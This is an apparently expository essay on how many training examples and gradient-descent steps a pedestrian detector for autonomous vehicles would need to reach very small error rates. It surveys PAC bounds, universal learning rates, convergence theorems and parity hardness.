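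The amount of driving required also depends on what counts as an example. The target of one miss in 100,000 applied to critical situations, which arose once in 100 hours. At $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the realizable rate gives $10^8$ situations, or $10^{10}$ hours of driving, which would take the same thousand vehicles about 3,300 years. The proven minimum would still take them a century. A developer relying on these guarantees would have to stage or simulate most of the situations.

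### Why the bounds fail for deep networks

A network with ten million parameters typically has a VC dimension $d$ of at least that order. At the realizable rate of $d/n$, guaranteeing an error of 1 per cent with $d = 10^7$ takes a billion examples. Yet engineers routinely train networks of this size to useful accuracy on about a million images. With $n = 10^6$, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

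The bound is loose partly because it covers a wide range of distributions. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that real data are rarely the worst case, and that experiments in the early 1990s found errors falling much faster than PAC theory predicts. The classical bound also covers every classifier that fits the training set, including bad ones that gradient descent may never reach. These points explain why the bound can't determine whether a particular network has a small true error, but they don't show that it does.

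Aviation regulators have had to face this gap. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up developing an autopilot, on *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. The project lasted ten months and used visual landing guidance as its test case (Airscope, *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, 2020). EASA presented the report as a first major step towards "learning assurance", a process for justifying trust in a trained component. The project concluded that using neural networks in safety-critical avionics was technically feasible (Aviation Today, 2021).

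Learning assurance requires a justified limit on the errors a network will make on new inputs. The PAC rates don't provide one for a network of ordinary size. A later EASA project on approving machine learning made a "generalization guarantee" a separate research task. Another of its tasks was assessing whether data are complete and representative, and it found a notable lack of tools for this. Although a generalization guarantee was feasible in principle, evidently none was ready to use.

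### When far fewer examples are enough

PAC theory lets the worst distribution change with the size of the training set. A developer faces one distribution, fixed by where and how the vehicle drives, and can keep adding examples from it. Bousquet and colleagues ask how fast the true error can fall in that setting. They call a class universally learnable at a rate $R(n)$ if some learner achieves

$$\mathbb{E}[E(\hat f_n)] \le C\,R(cn)$$

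for every realizable distribution, where the constants $C$ and $c$ may differ from one distribution to the next. They prove that, apart from trivial classes, only three cases exist. The error can fall exponentially, like $e^{-n}$, or linearly, like $1/n$, or the class forces arbitrarily slow learning.

The braking rule illustrates the difference between the first two. Suppose obstacles appear at random distances up to 100 metres and the sensor measures them exactly. The learner can narrow the threshold down only to the gap between the farthest "brake" example and the nearest "don't brake" example. That gap shrinks like $1/n$, so reaching an error of $10^{-8}$ takes on the order of a hundred million examples.

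If the sensor reports only whole metres, the learned rule is exactly right once the training set includes both the longest distance at which the car should brake and the shortest at which it should not. If each whole-metre value has a probability of 1 per cent, the chance that $n$ examples miss at least one of these two distances is at most $2 \times 0.99^n$. With 2,000 examples, both this chance and the expected error are below $10^{-8}$.

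Exponential learning is possible exactly when a learner who sees examples one at a time can make only a finite number of mistakes, even if an opponent chooses the examples. The class of all classifiers is at the other extreme. For any learner and any rate of improvement, however slow, there is a distribution on which the error exceeds that rate again and again, so nobody can predict how long the learner will take to reach a target error. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the three cases to more than two classes, which a detector needs if it must also recognise cyclists.

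If some network in the class makes no errors, trained networks formally fall in the exponential case, because a computer stores each parameter with a limited number of digits, which makes the class finite, and every finite class is exponentially learnable. But the guaranteed speed depends on the smallest nonzero true error of any network in the class. If one network is wrong on one image in $10^{12}$, the bound starts to fall appreciably only after roughly $10^{12}$ examples. Similarly, in the braking rule, a boundary distance that occurs once in a million examples delays the rapid fall until the training set has millions of examples.

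How fast the error falls also depends on the learner. Bousquet and colleagues construct a class of classifiers for which one learner's error falls exponentially fast, while the error of another learner that also minimises the training error can fall arbitrarily slowly. The inputs come in groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each classifier answers "pedestrian" on at least half of one group and "clear" everywhere else. If the right answer is always "clear", a learner can pick a group whose inputs are mostly missing from the training set and answer "pedestrian" on the missing ones. It then makes no training errors but is wrong on at least half the group.

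Prior work proves that the error of SGD can fall exponentially with the number of examples under margin assumptions, which roughly require that few cases are close to ambiguous. These results are less encouraging for ambiguous images, such as a half-hidden child at dusk, than for clear images in daylight. The constants also depend on an unknown data distribution, so a developer would have to estimate the learning curve from measurements instead of deriving it.

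### When every input has to be right

The rates so far all bound the average error. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) examines how many examples are needed to be accurate on every input. The unknown function is a neural network with ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The learner is given the network's architecture and a limit on the size of its coefficients. It can query the function at any points, choosing each based on earlier answers, and the answers are noise-free.

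These are generous terms, and the result is still discouraging. For a network with $k$ inputs, $L$ layers of width up to $3k$ and coefficients of at most $c$, guaranteeing an error below 1/1024 on every input takes at least

$$m \ge 2^k \cdot c^{kL} \cdot (3k)^{k(L-2)}$$

queries. With 15 inputs, 7 layers and $c = 2$, this is about $10^{160}$, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The bound holds for every learning algorithm, SGD included, and assumes nothing about computing time.

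The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network can represent a spike, a function that is zero everywhere except in one small box, where it rises to a peak. Dividing each of 15 inputs into ten intervals gives $10^{15}$ boxes, so a billion queries miss almost all of them. If the spike is in a box that the queries miss, the learner receives the same answers as it would for a function that is zero everywhere. More layers and larger coefficients allow taller spikes, which is why the formula includes depth. The spike barely affects the average error because its box is so small. For average squared error, Berner and colleagues note that the number of examples need only grow polynomially with the number of inputs.

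They also trained networks to imitate other networks with one or three inputs, in 8,640 runs with between 100 and 100,000 examples. The largest error stayed clearly above the average error because of spikes between the training points. In a separate illustration with 1,000 examples of a wavy one-dimensional function, the average error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much.

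The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that any learner fails to reproduce at least one network, so it is unclear how far it applies to road images. Whether typical networks are as hard to reproduce is an open question, and Berner and colleagues say that knowledge of the problem's structure could overcome this limit. The correct outputs for a pedestrian detector may contain few isolated spikes, since moving a person slightly rarely changes whether a person is there. But the developer would need more than the training data to establish that structure.

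### Does a vehicle need the average or the every-input form?

The numerical targets in safety standards, such as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, are averages. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues doubt that a perfect network exists for any real application, because failures are too easy to find. On this view, requiring correctness on every input would rule out trained perception, so the sensible aim is a statistical guarantee.

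However, an average error rate can change when the mix of images changes. Suppose a detector always misses people on electric unicycles, who appear in one in a billion images when the developer collects the data. This fault causes errors at a rate of $10^{-9}$, well below a target of $10^{-8}$. If electric unicycles become a thousand times as common, the same fault causes errors at a rate of $10^{-6}$, a hundred times the target.

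A guarantee on the average can absorb some change of this kind. If no kind of image becomes more than $r$ times as frequent, then

$$E_{\text{new}} \le r\,E_{\text{old}}.$$

To tolerate $r = 100$, the developer must train to an error target 100 times smaller. This takes about 100 times as many examples at the realizable rate and 10,000 times as many at the squared rate. The every-input form corresponds to letting $r$ grow without limit, as when an attacker chooses the inputs.

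For ordinary driving, then, a vehicle needs a small average error, weighted by harm and stated for defined conditions with some allowance for change. Separate targets for known dangerous situations make this requirement stricter. For deliberate attacks, the right requirement is a small error on every input, but the theorem of Berner and colleagues makes it unlikely that training on examples alone could ever achieve this.

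### Fitting the data exactly and still failing

In PAC classification with a small $d$, a developer can return any classifier without training errors and lose at most a logarithmic factor. Networks with more parameters than examples have no such protection. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, show how badly things can go even when the loss is convex, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. (An ERM, or empirical risk minimiser, is a model with the lowest possible training loss.)

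One construction has $m$ training examples and $6m$ parameters. With probability at least one half, every model whose training loss is within about $m^{-3/2}$ of the minimum has a true loss that exceeds the lowest possible by a constant independent of $m$. In earlier constructions, either some minimisers of the training loss also had low true loss, or the number of parameters was exponential in $m$.

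The examples in this problem come from $2m$ equally likely kinds, so a training set of $m$ examples always lacks at least half of them. One block of parameters records which kinds are present. A term in the loss links that block to a second one and pushes the second towards values that give zero loss on the kinds present but a high loss on many of the absent ones. Minimizing the training loss therefore produces a model that does badly on many of the kinds it hasn't seen.

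The problem is still learnable. SGD and training with a penalty on large parameters both reach an excess true loss of order $1/\sqrt m$, regardless of the number of parameters, and neither has to minimize the training loss. Guaranteeing an excess loss of $10^{-8}$ this way would take about $10^{16}$ examples. Gradient descent on the full training set also works if it stops early enough. With a million examples, $10^{12}$ steps of size $10^{-9}$ give an excess loss of around 0.001. Burla and Livni prove that gradient descent can overfit by a constant amount once the step size times the number of steps reaches about $m^{3/2}$. For a million examples, that threshold is $10^9$, which would take a million times as many steps of the same size.

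This is a worst case that requires a loss with kinks, so it does not apply to the smooth logistic loss. It also does not show that trained detectors behave this way. It does rule out a general argument from a very low training loss to a low true loss, even when the loss is convex. Leaving constants aside, Burla and Livni show that with a million examples, the models within $10^{-9}$ of the minimum can all fail, but some model within $10^{-3}$ always generalises. It is not known whether all models can fail at the levels in between, which include the loss of $7 \times 10^{-8}$ that guarantees a training error below $10^{-7}$.

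## How long does gradient descent take to reach a small error?

A training loss of $7 \times 10^{-8}$ guarantees a training error below $10^{-7}$. The number of steps gradient descent takes to bring the loss that low is the convergence time. Theorems about convergence time differ by many orders of magnitude because they assume different things about the data, the loss and the step size. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and $\gamma$ is the margin.

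| Assumption | What $\epsilon$ limits | Steps needed | Increase from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step removes a fixed share of the loss | training loss | $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ | 4 times |
| Separable data, small fixed steps | training loss | $1/\epsilon$ | $10^6$ times |
| Separable data, large fixed steps | training loss | $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ | $10^3$ times |
| Separable data, steps adapted to the loss | training loss | $1/\gamma^2$ | none |
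| Noisy gradients, strongly curved loss | expected loss above the minimum | $1/\epsilon$ | $10^6$ times |
| Noisy gradients, other convex losses | expected loss above the minimum | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $10^{12}$ times |
| Noisy gradients, no ambiguous images | true error above the irreducible part | $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ | 4 times |

A formula that grows slowly doesn't always mean a short wait, because some of the missing constants are enormous.

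### When each step removes a fixed share of the loss

Suppose the loss curves upwards in every direction of parameter space, with a curvature between $\mu$ and $\beta$. Such a loss is called strongly convex. A step of size $1/\beta$ lowers it by at least $\|\nabla L\|^2/(2\beta)$, and strong convexity ensures that $\|\nabla L\|^2 \ge 2\mu(L - L^*)$, where $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss. Together these give

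$$L(w_{t+1}) - L^* \le \left(1 - \frac{\mu}{\beta}\right)\big(L(w_t) - L^*\big).$$

Gradient descent takes about $(\beta/\mu)\ln(1/\epsilon)$ steps to reduce the excess loss from 1 to $\epsilon$. That is $4.6\,\beta/\mu$ steps for $\epsilon = 10^{-2}$ and $18.4\,\beta/\mu$ steps for $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$.

The ratio $\beta/\mu$ can be very large when some situations are rare. Suppose one parameter matters only for images of wheelchair users, who appear in one image in a million. The loss is an average over all images, so its curvature along that parameter is about a millionth of what it would be if every image showed a wheelchair user. If the other curvatures are of ordinary size, $\beta/\mu$ is around a million, and gradient descent takes about 18 million steps to reach an error of $10^{-8}$. The number of steps grows in proportion to the rarity of the situation, but only logarithmically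 as the target error shrinks.

The loss of a neural network is not convex, but a very wide network can behave as if it were. Jentzen and Kröger (2026), in *Convergence rates for gradient descent*, prove this for networks with one hidden layer, in a theorem first posted in 2021. The activation can be ReLU, the loss is the mean squared error on $m$ training examples with distinct inputs, and training starts from random parameters and leaves the output weights where they started. With enough hidden units, each parameter moves so little that the outputs depend almost linearly on the parameters. The errors on the $m$ examples then shrink at speeds set by a nearly constant $m \times m$ matrix, whose entries measure how much a step on one example changes the output on another. If $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix,

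$$L(w_t) \le \left(1 - \frac{\eta\lambda}{m}\right)^t L(w_0)$$

at every step, with probability at least $1 - p$. The guarantee holds if the width $k$ and the step size $\eta$ satisfy

$$k \ge \frac{m^7}{c\,p^4 \min(\lambda, \lambda^5)}, \qquad \eta \le \frac{c\,p^2\min(\lambda, 1/\lambda)}{m},$$

for some constant $c$ below 1.

With only 1,000 examples, $p = 0.01$, $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 1$, which is more generous than the theorem allows, the hidden layer needs $10^{29}$ units. The largest permitted step size is $10^{-7}$, so each step reduces the loss by one part in $10^{10}$. Reaching $10^{-2}$ of the starting loss takes 46 billion steps, and reaching $10^{-8}$ takes 184 billion, still four times as many.

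Driving data would make the conditions harder to meet. Two nearly identical images, such as successive frames from a camera, push $\lambda$ towards zero. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the required width grows by a further factor of $10^{10}$ and the number of steps by $10^4$. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and engineers routinely train far narrower networks to a training loss near zero. The theorem explains how training can reach such a low loss, but it gives no usable estimate of how long a real detector would take to train, and it does not cover error on new images.

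### Why the logistic loss slows down

On separable data, the logistic loss has no minimum to curve around. It keeps falling as the parameters grow, and it flattens as it falls. Take a single image with score $z$ and one parameter equal to that score. Once $z$ is large, the loss and its slope are both about $e^{-z}$. With a step size of 1, each step raises $z$ by about $e^{-z}$, so after $t$ steps

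$$z \approx \ln t, \qquad L \approx \frac{1}{t}.$$

Gradient descent takes 100 steps to reach a loss of $10^{-2}$ and 100 million to reach $10^{-8}$, although $z$ rises only from 4.6 to 18.4. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, prove that a fixed margin on every image, however wide, is not enough to make the loss shrink by a constant factor per step, because the squared slope vanishes faster than the loss does.

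Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that the same thing happens for a linear classifier on any separable dataset. If the fixed step is small enough, the parameters eventually follow

$$w(t) = \hat w \ln t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ points in the direction of the classifier with the widest margin and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The loss falls as $1/t$. The preference for $\hat w$ is called an implicit bias, since infinitely many classifiers separate the data and nothing in the loss mentions the margin. It arises because the influence of an image falls exponentially with its score. An image whose score is 5 lower than another's has about 150 times the influence, so the images closest to the boundary end up determining the direction. Ji and Telgarsky proved convergence to the same classifier in parallel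 work, with a slower guaranteed rate, and also analysed data that are not separable.

The direction settles very slowly. $\rho(t)$ stays about the same size while the rest grows as $\ln t$, so the margin's shortfall from its best value shrinks only as $1/\ln t$. If the shortfall were exactly $1/\ln t$, reaching $10^{-2}$ would take $e^{100}$ steps, or about $3 \times 10^{43}$. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) shows that no loss in a broad family does better with a fixed step. For the closely related exponential loss $e^{-z}$, it improves the rate to $\ln(t)/\sqrt t$ by using larger steps. If the shortfall were exactly $\ln(t)/\sqrt t$, reaching $10^{-2}$ would take about 2 million steps, and reaching $10^{-8}$ would take about $2 \times 10^{19}$.

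A detector does not need the widest possible margin. According to *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (Shamir, 2020), a fixed fraction of that margin on nearly all training examples is enough for a low true error, and gradient descent gets there in a number of steps that grows polynomially with $1/\gamma$. The $1/\ln t$ rate may still matter for long training runs. Soudry and colleagues suggest that it helps explain why accuracy on new data often keeps improving after the training error has reached zero.

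### One rare image and a hundred million steps

How long does the training error itself take to fall? For a step size of 1 and examples scaled to lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, Shamir uses a bound due to Ji and Telgarsky:

$$L(w_T) \le \frac{1}{T} + \frac{\ln^2 T}{2\gamma^2 T}.$$

Suppose the margin $\gamma$ is 0.1 and the target training error is $10^{-6}$. Without the logarithm and the constants, the bound is $1/(\gamma^2 T)$, which reaches the target after $10^8$ steps. The full bound reaches it after about $4 \times 10^{10}$ steps.

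Shamir also constructs data on which gradient descent really is slow. Here is a version with a million images and two measurements per image, where the signs already include the correct answer, so that a correct score is positive. All but one of the images are at $(1, 0)$, and the rare one is at $(-0.5, 0.3)$. The classifier $w = (w_1, w_2)$ gives the common images a score of $w_1$ and the rare image a score of $-0.5w_1 + 0.3w_2$. Early in training, the common images push $w_1$ up, which makes the score of the rare image worse. By the time $w_1$ levels off at about 15, $w_2$ has to reach 25 to make up for it. But the rare image contributes only a millionth of the average loss, so each step raises $w_2$ by at most $3 \times 10^{-7}$. Gradient descent therefore gets this image wrong for nearly 100 million steps. (Shamir's theorem, which covers every step size up to 1, guarantees a wait of about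 4 million.)

The perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s, solves the same problem almost immediately. It goes through the images one at a time and changes the parameters only when it makes a mistake, by adding the misclassified image to $w$. On these data, it finds a separating classifier after five corrections in three passes. In general, it makes at most $1/\gamma^2$ mistakes, or 100 for a margin of 0.1, however many images there are. The proof is short. Let $w^*$ be a separating classifier of length 1 with margin $\gamma$. Each correction raises $w \cdot w^*$ by at least $\gamma$, while the squared length of $w$ grows by at most 1, because the score of the added image was not positive. After $M$ corrections,

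$$\gamma M \le w \cdot w^* \le \|w\| \le \sqrt M,$$

and so $M \le 1/\gamma^2$.

The perceptron is faster because it gives each mistake full weight however rare the image is, whereas gradient descent on the average loss scales an image's influence by its share of the data. SGD also needs around 100 million steps on these data, but it uses one image per step, so it makes only about 100 passes through the data, compared with nearly 100 million for full gradient descent.

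### Noisy gradients

Training images often carry noise that repetition does not remove, such as disagreement among labellers. Suppose labellers call a certain kind of dark shape a pedestrian 60 per cent of the time. A model that estimates this share from $n$ labels has an expected squared error of $0.24/n$, so reaching an error of $10^{-2}$ takes 24 labels and reaching $10^{-8}$ takes 24 million.

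SGD behaves the same way when each step uses a fresh example. Averaging $n$ noisy gradients leaves an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ in the parameters. If the loss is strongly curved around its minimum, the excess loss is proportional to the square of that error and falls as $1/n$. Without such curvature, it may fall only as $1/\sqrt n$. Reaching an excess of $10^{-8}$ therefore takes on the order of $10^8$ steps with strong curvature and can take $10^{16}$ without it, as in Burla and Livni's problem. Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2017), in *Exponential Convergence of Testing Error for Stochastic Gradient Methods*, note that these rates are the best possible for an algorithm that uses only noisy gradients. Methods that revisit a fixed training set and cancel part of the noise can reduce the training loss exponentially fast, but their guarantees do not extend to new images.

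The number of errors can fall much faster than the loss. For the dark shapes, the model only has to learn whether the share is above one half. The probability that the majority of $n$ labels gives the wrong answer is at most $e^{-0.02n}$, which drops below $10^{-8}$ after about 920 labels. Reaching the same accuracy in the loss takes 24 million labels.

Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues extend this argument to SGD with squared loss and kernel methods, which are linear models over a very large, possibly infinite, set of features. Their main condition is that some $\delta > 0$ exists with

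$$|\mathbb{E}(y \mid x)| \ge \delta \quad \text{for essentially every image } x.$$

In other words, for every image, at least a share $(1+\delta)/2$ of labels must agree. The dark shapes meet the condition with $\delta = 0.2$. A further condition requires a model of limited size to give every image the right sign with a score of at least $\delta/2$. Once SGD is close enough to that model, all its answers match those of the best possible classifier, and its excess error is exactly zero. What remains is the chance of an unlucky run. After a warm-up period, the expected excess error is therefore at most

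$$4e^{-\delta^2 K (n+1)},$$

where $K$ depends on the data and on the strength of the penalty on large parameters. The number of examples grows as $1/\delta^2$, so labels that split 51 to 49 require at least 100 times as many as labels that split 60 to 40.

Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Exponential Convergence Rates of Expected Classification Errors* (2018) covers the logistic loss, though it still assumes that the best classifier belongs to the chosen class. Running $n$ steps with a kernel takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, or $10^{16}$ for a hundred million images. *Exponential Convergence Rates of Classification Errors on Learning with SGD* (2019) obtains the exponential rate with a limited number of random features in place of the full kernel, which can reduce this computation.

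### Do road scenes meet the condition?

Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues think that image classification fits their condition well. Their example is cars and pedestrians, which people rarely confuse, so the noise in the labels is far below one half. This is plausible for a typical photograph, but the condition has to hold for practically all images, and the paper includes no measurements from road images.

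A detector that distinguishes "pedestrian" from "clear" is likely to violate this condition. When a child steps out from behind a van, the camera first records no part of the child, then the tip of a shoe, then half a leg. Near the point where the labels change from "clear" to "pedestrian", labellers will split almost evenly. The same happens as a distant figure grows from one pixel to fifty. If labellers split evenly on one image in ten hours of driving, at ten images a second, that image alone contributes an irreducible error of about $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ per image. Training would not reduce this error, because the exponential rate applies only to error above the irreducible part.

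A weaker version of the condition allows some ambiguous images, as long as they become rare quickly enough near an even split. Learning is then faster than with no condition, but the rate is no longer exponential. A developer might do better to treat a whole three-second encounter, rather than a single image, as one case. Most of the ambiguity then disappears, because a child who steps into the road is clearly visible by the end. The condition might then hold for nearly all encounters in daylight. It would probably still fail for a person lying in the road at night, who can remain ambiguous until it is too late to brake.

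### More steps cannot replace more images

For separable data without noise, Shamir bounds the true error after $T$ steps on $n$ training images. Up to logarithms, it is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2 T} + \frac{1}{\gamma^2 n}.$$

With a margin of 0.1 and a million images, the second term is $10^{-4}$, and further training does not lower it. A target of $10^{-8}$ requires about $10^{10}$ images and as many steps. The formula resembles the realizable rate from PAC learning, with $1/\gamma^2 = 100$ in place of the VC dimension, so a model with millions of parameters may need relatively few examples if the margin is wide. Shamir describes this rate as essentially the best any learning algorithm can achieve in this setting.

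The perceptron needs just as many images, even though it needs very few corrections. On a single pass through $10^{10}$ fresh images, it makes at most 100 mistakes, an average rate of $10^{-8}$.

Schliserman and Koren (2023), in *Tight Risk Bounds for Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, give upper and lower bounds that match up to constants and logarithms. For losses with an exponential tail, the expected loss on new images is of order

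$$\frac{\ln^2 T}{\gamma^2 T} + \frac{\ln^2 T}{\gamma^2 n}$$

in the worst case. The lower bound for the second term uses a distribution with two common kinds of image and a third that has a probability of $1/n$. The third kind is missing from the training set about 37 per cent of the time, and the classifier then gets it wrong. This adds only $1/n$ to the true error. The expected loss is much larger, because the loss in this construction grows with the square of a wrong score, and the scores themselves grow as training continues.

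So the lower bound applies to the expected loss, not the true error. Schliserman and Koren point out that long training can raise the expected loss on new images without raising the number of errors. A developer who cares about errors may therefore stop too early if they stop as soon as the loss on held-out images starts to rise.

### Large steps

The $1/\epsilon$ rate for the training loss depends on using a small fixed step size. Classical theory keeps the step size below $2/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the largest curvature, because a larger step can overshoot and raise the loss. Gong and Li report that Wu and colleagues instead set the step size in proportion to the planned number of steps, $T$. After an initial oscillation, the loss falls to about $1/T^2$. At that rate, reducing the loss from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-8}$ takes a thousand times as many steps instead of a million.

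In *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (2026), Crawshaw and Liu show that for data with two measurements per example, gradient descent with a sufficiently large step size reaches any target loss in a number of steps that does not depend on the target. Gong and Li prove a rate faster than $1/T^2$ for any number of measurements, and *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (2026) claims that the number of steps is also independent of the target loss for problems with more than two classes.

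Another approach is to increase the step size as the loss falls. Zhang and colleagues, whose lower bound of order $1/\gamma^2$ steps gave the earlier figure of $10^{12}$, show that gradient descent can match that bound this way. After at most $1/\gamma^2$ steps, the loss is at most about $e^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a constant that can be set as high as desired. For a margin of 0.1, 100 steps are enough whether the target loss is $10^{-2}$ or $10^{-8}$. Suppose the rare image among a million is the only mistake left. Averaging gives it little weight, but the average loss is also small, so the step becomes correspondingly large and restores most of that weight.

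Large steps may not be necessary at the start. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) uses a simple schedule of increasing step sizes that avoids the oscillating phase and still makes the loss fall exponentially. A later paper cites the result as "stretched exponential", a term for a slower fall such as $e^{-\sqrt t}$. If the loss followed that formula, reaching $10^{-8}$ would take 16 times as many steps as reaching $10^{-2}$.

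Once a linear classifier makes no training errors, multiplying all its parameters by ten lowers the loss without changing any of its answers. For example, raising an image's score from 0.5 to 5 cuts its loss from 0.47 to 0.007. Much of the gain from huge steps comes from this kind of scaling, which doesn't help meet a safety target. Gradient descent with huge steps does, however, separate the training data in $1/\gamma^2$ steps, even when a few images are very rare. The true error still depends on the number of training images, and the guarantees require separable data. One mislabelled image can make the data inseparable.

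Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, explain why the oscillations die out, using a loss with only two parameters:

$$L(x, y) = e^{-x}y^2.$$

This is a valley along the $x$-axis whose walls become less steep as $x$ grows. Suppose gradient descent starts at $x = 0$, $y = 0.1$, with a step size of 10. The first step overshoots to $y = -1.9$, and the loss jumps from 0.01 to 3.3. At that point the loss also falls steeply as $x$ grows, so the second step moves to $x \approx 33$, where the valley is almost flat and the loss is about $6 \times 10^{-12}$. A step size of 0.1 never overshoots, but it needs 48 steps to reach a loss that low.

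The slower run has the advantage of ending almost exactly on the floor of the valley. The faster run ends at $y \approx 32$, far up the side, and stays there because the slope has almost vanished. In the classification problems that Tarmoun and colleagues study, the floor corresponds to the direction with the widest margin. They find that after large steps, a classifier can take a long time to reach this direction, although it eventually does. A few large steps may therefore produce a very low loss but a narrower margin than a slower run would.

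### What the theorems leave out

**Feature learning.** Nearly all these results concern linear models, or networks so wide that they behave like linear ones. A real detector also has to learn its features, such as edges, limbs and wheels, and for some tasks gradient descent makes no progress on this in any feasible time. Even when it succeeds, learning the features may take much longer than fitting the training data. In "grokking", a network reaches nearly perfect accuracy on its training set and only much later on new data. Tan and colleagues study this in small networks that learn addition modulo 113, and prove a version of it for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU units. If the gap between the scores of the right answers and the other scores keeps growing at a steady rate, the training loss reaches $\epsilon$ in a time of order $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. The learned representation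 takes polynomial time to simplify. For networks with ReLU units, their argument applies only after the pattern of active units has stopped changing. A developer who ends training when the loss reaches its target could therefore do so before the network has learned the rule that works on new roads.

**Finite precision.** The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but networks commonly train with numbers of 32 bits or fewer. On the million images with one rare case, full gradient descent has to raise $w_2$ to about 25 in steps of at most $3 \times 10^{-7}$. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ apart, so the computer rounds each addition back to the value it started from. $w_2$ therefore stops at 8, and the network keeps getting the rare image wrong however long it trains. SGD avoids this problem because its steps can be as large as 0.3 when it draws the rare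 image. Giving rare images more weight would also help, and in some settings it restores a $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ rate.

**Changing data.** Every rate in this section assumes a fixed training set or a fixed distribution, but roads and vehicles change. SGD usually has to take smaller and smaller steps to average out noise. In one schedule that Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues analyse, the step size falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so after $10^8$ examples it is a ten-thousandth of its initial value. If electric unicycles appear on the roads at that point, each new image of one moves the model a ten-thousandth as far as it would have at the start. The developer can raise the step size again, but this also increases the noise, and the guarantee for the old data no longer holds.

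## Are there tasks on which gradient descent never gets there?

Gradient descent learns only if the gradient depends on the right answers. On some artificial tasks, the gradient is almost the same whatever the right answers are, so training makes no progress in any feasible time, even if the network could represent the solution perfectly and the data contain no noise. Nobody has shown that recognising pedestrians is such a task, and for most images it almost certainly isn't. This is less reassuring when the error target is very small, because meeting it then also depends on the few images in a million where the usual cues fail.

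### Parity

In the parity task, the input is a string of $d$ bits, and the answer depends on a hidden subset of them. It is $+1$ if the subset contains an even number of ones and $-1$ if it contains an odd number. There are $2^d$ possible subsets and so $2^d$ possible rules. With two bits, there are four:

| Input | Neither bit counts | First bit counts | Second bit counts | Both bits count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
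| 00 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 01 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 11 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Any two of these rules agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated.

Suppose a network with output $f$ trains on the squared loss $\tfrac12(f-h)^2$, where $h$ is the hidden rule. If $g$ is the slope of the output with respect to one parameter, the slope of the average loss is

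$$\mathbb{E}[fg] - \mathbb{E}[hg].$$

Only the second term depends on the hidden rule. Suppose the parameter multiplies a unit that adds the two bits, so that $g$ is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. Then $\mathbb{E}[hg]$ is 1, −0.5, −0.5 and 0 for the four rules. The squares add up to 1.5, which is also the average of $g^2$. The same equality holds for every $g$ and every $d$, so the average squared signal over all $2^d$ rules is $\mathbb{E}[g^2]/2^d$.

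Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) prove a general version in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. For any collection of $N$ uncorrelated rules, the gradient's variance across the rules is at most $G^2/N$, where $G$ is an upper bound on how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help.

With 30 bits, the signal is typically about $1/33{,}000$ of the size of $g$. An average over $n$ random examples fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt n$, so a single step needs around a billion examples to distinguish the signal from this noise. With 48 bits, the signal shrinks to $6 \times 10^{-8}$ of the size of $g$, which is about the relative rounding error of a 32-bit floating-point number.

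Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU units, enough to represent every parity. Accuracy fell as $d$ grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. The data were sufficient to solve the task, because each example is a linear equation about which bits belong to the subset, and Gaussian elimination usually finds the subset from a few more than 30 examples.

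The theorem limits the information in an exact average gradient, but it does not prove that SGD fails. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) point out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual random inputs. The 2018 paper conjectures that gradient descent could learn parity in polynomial time from carefully chosen starting parameters, though ordinary random ones evidently don't have this effect.

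### Does driving contain parities?

A learner that has found 14 of the 15 bits that determine a parity still predicts it no better than chance. By contrast, a pedestrian detector that has learned to recognise only legs already beats chance, and gradient descent can then add recognition of heads, bicycles and pushchairs one at a time. This kind of partial credit is probably a large part of why training on photographs works, although it has only been observed in natural images, not proved.

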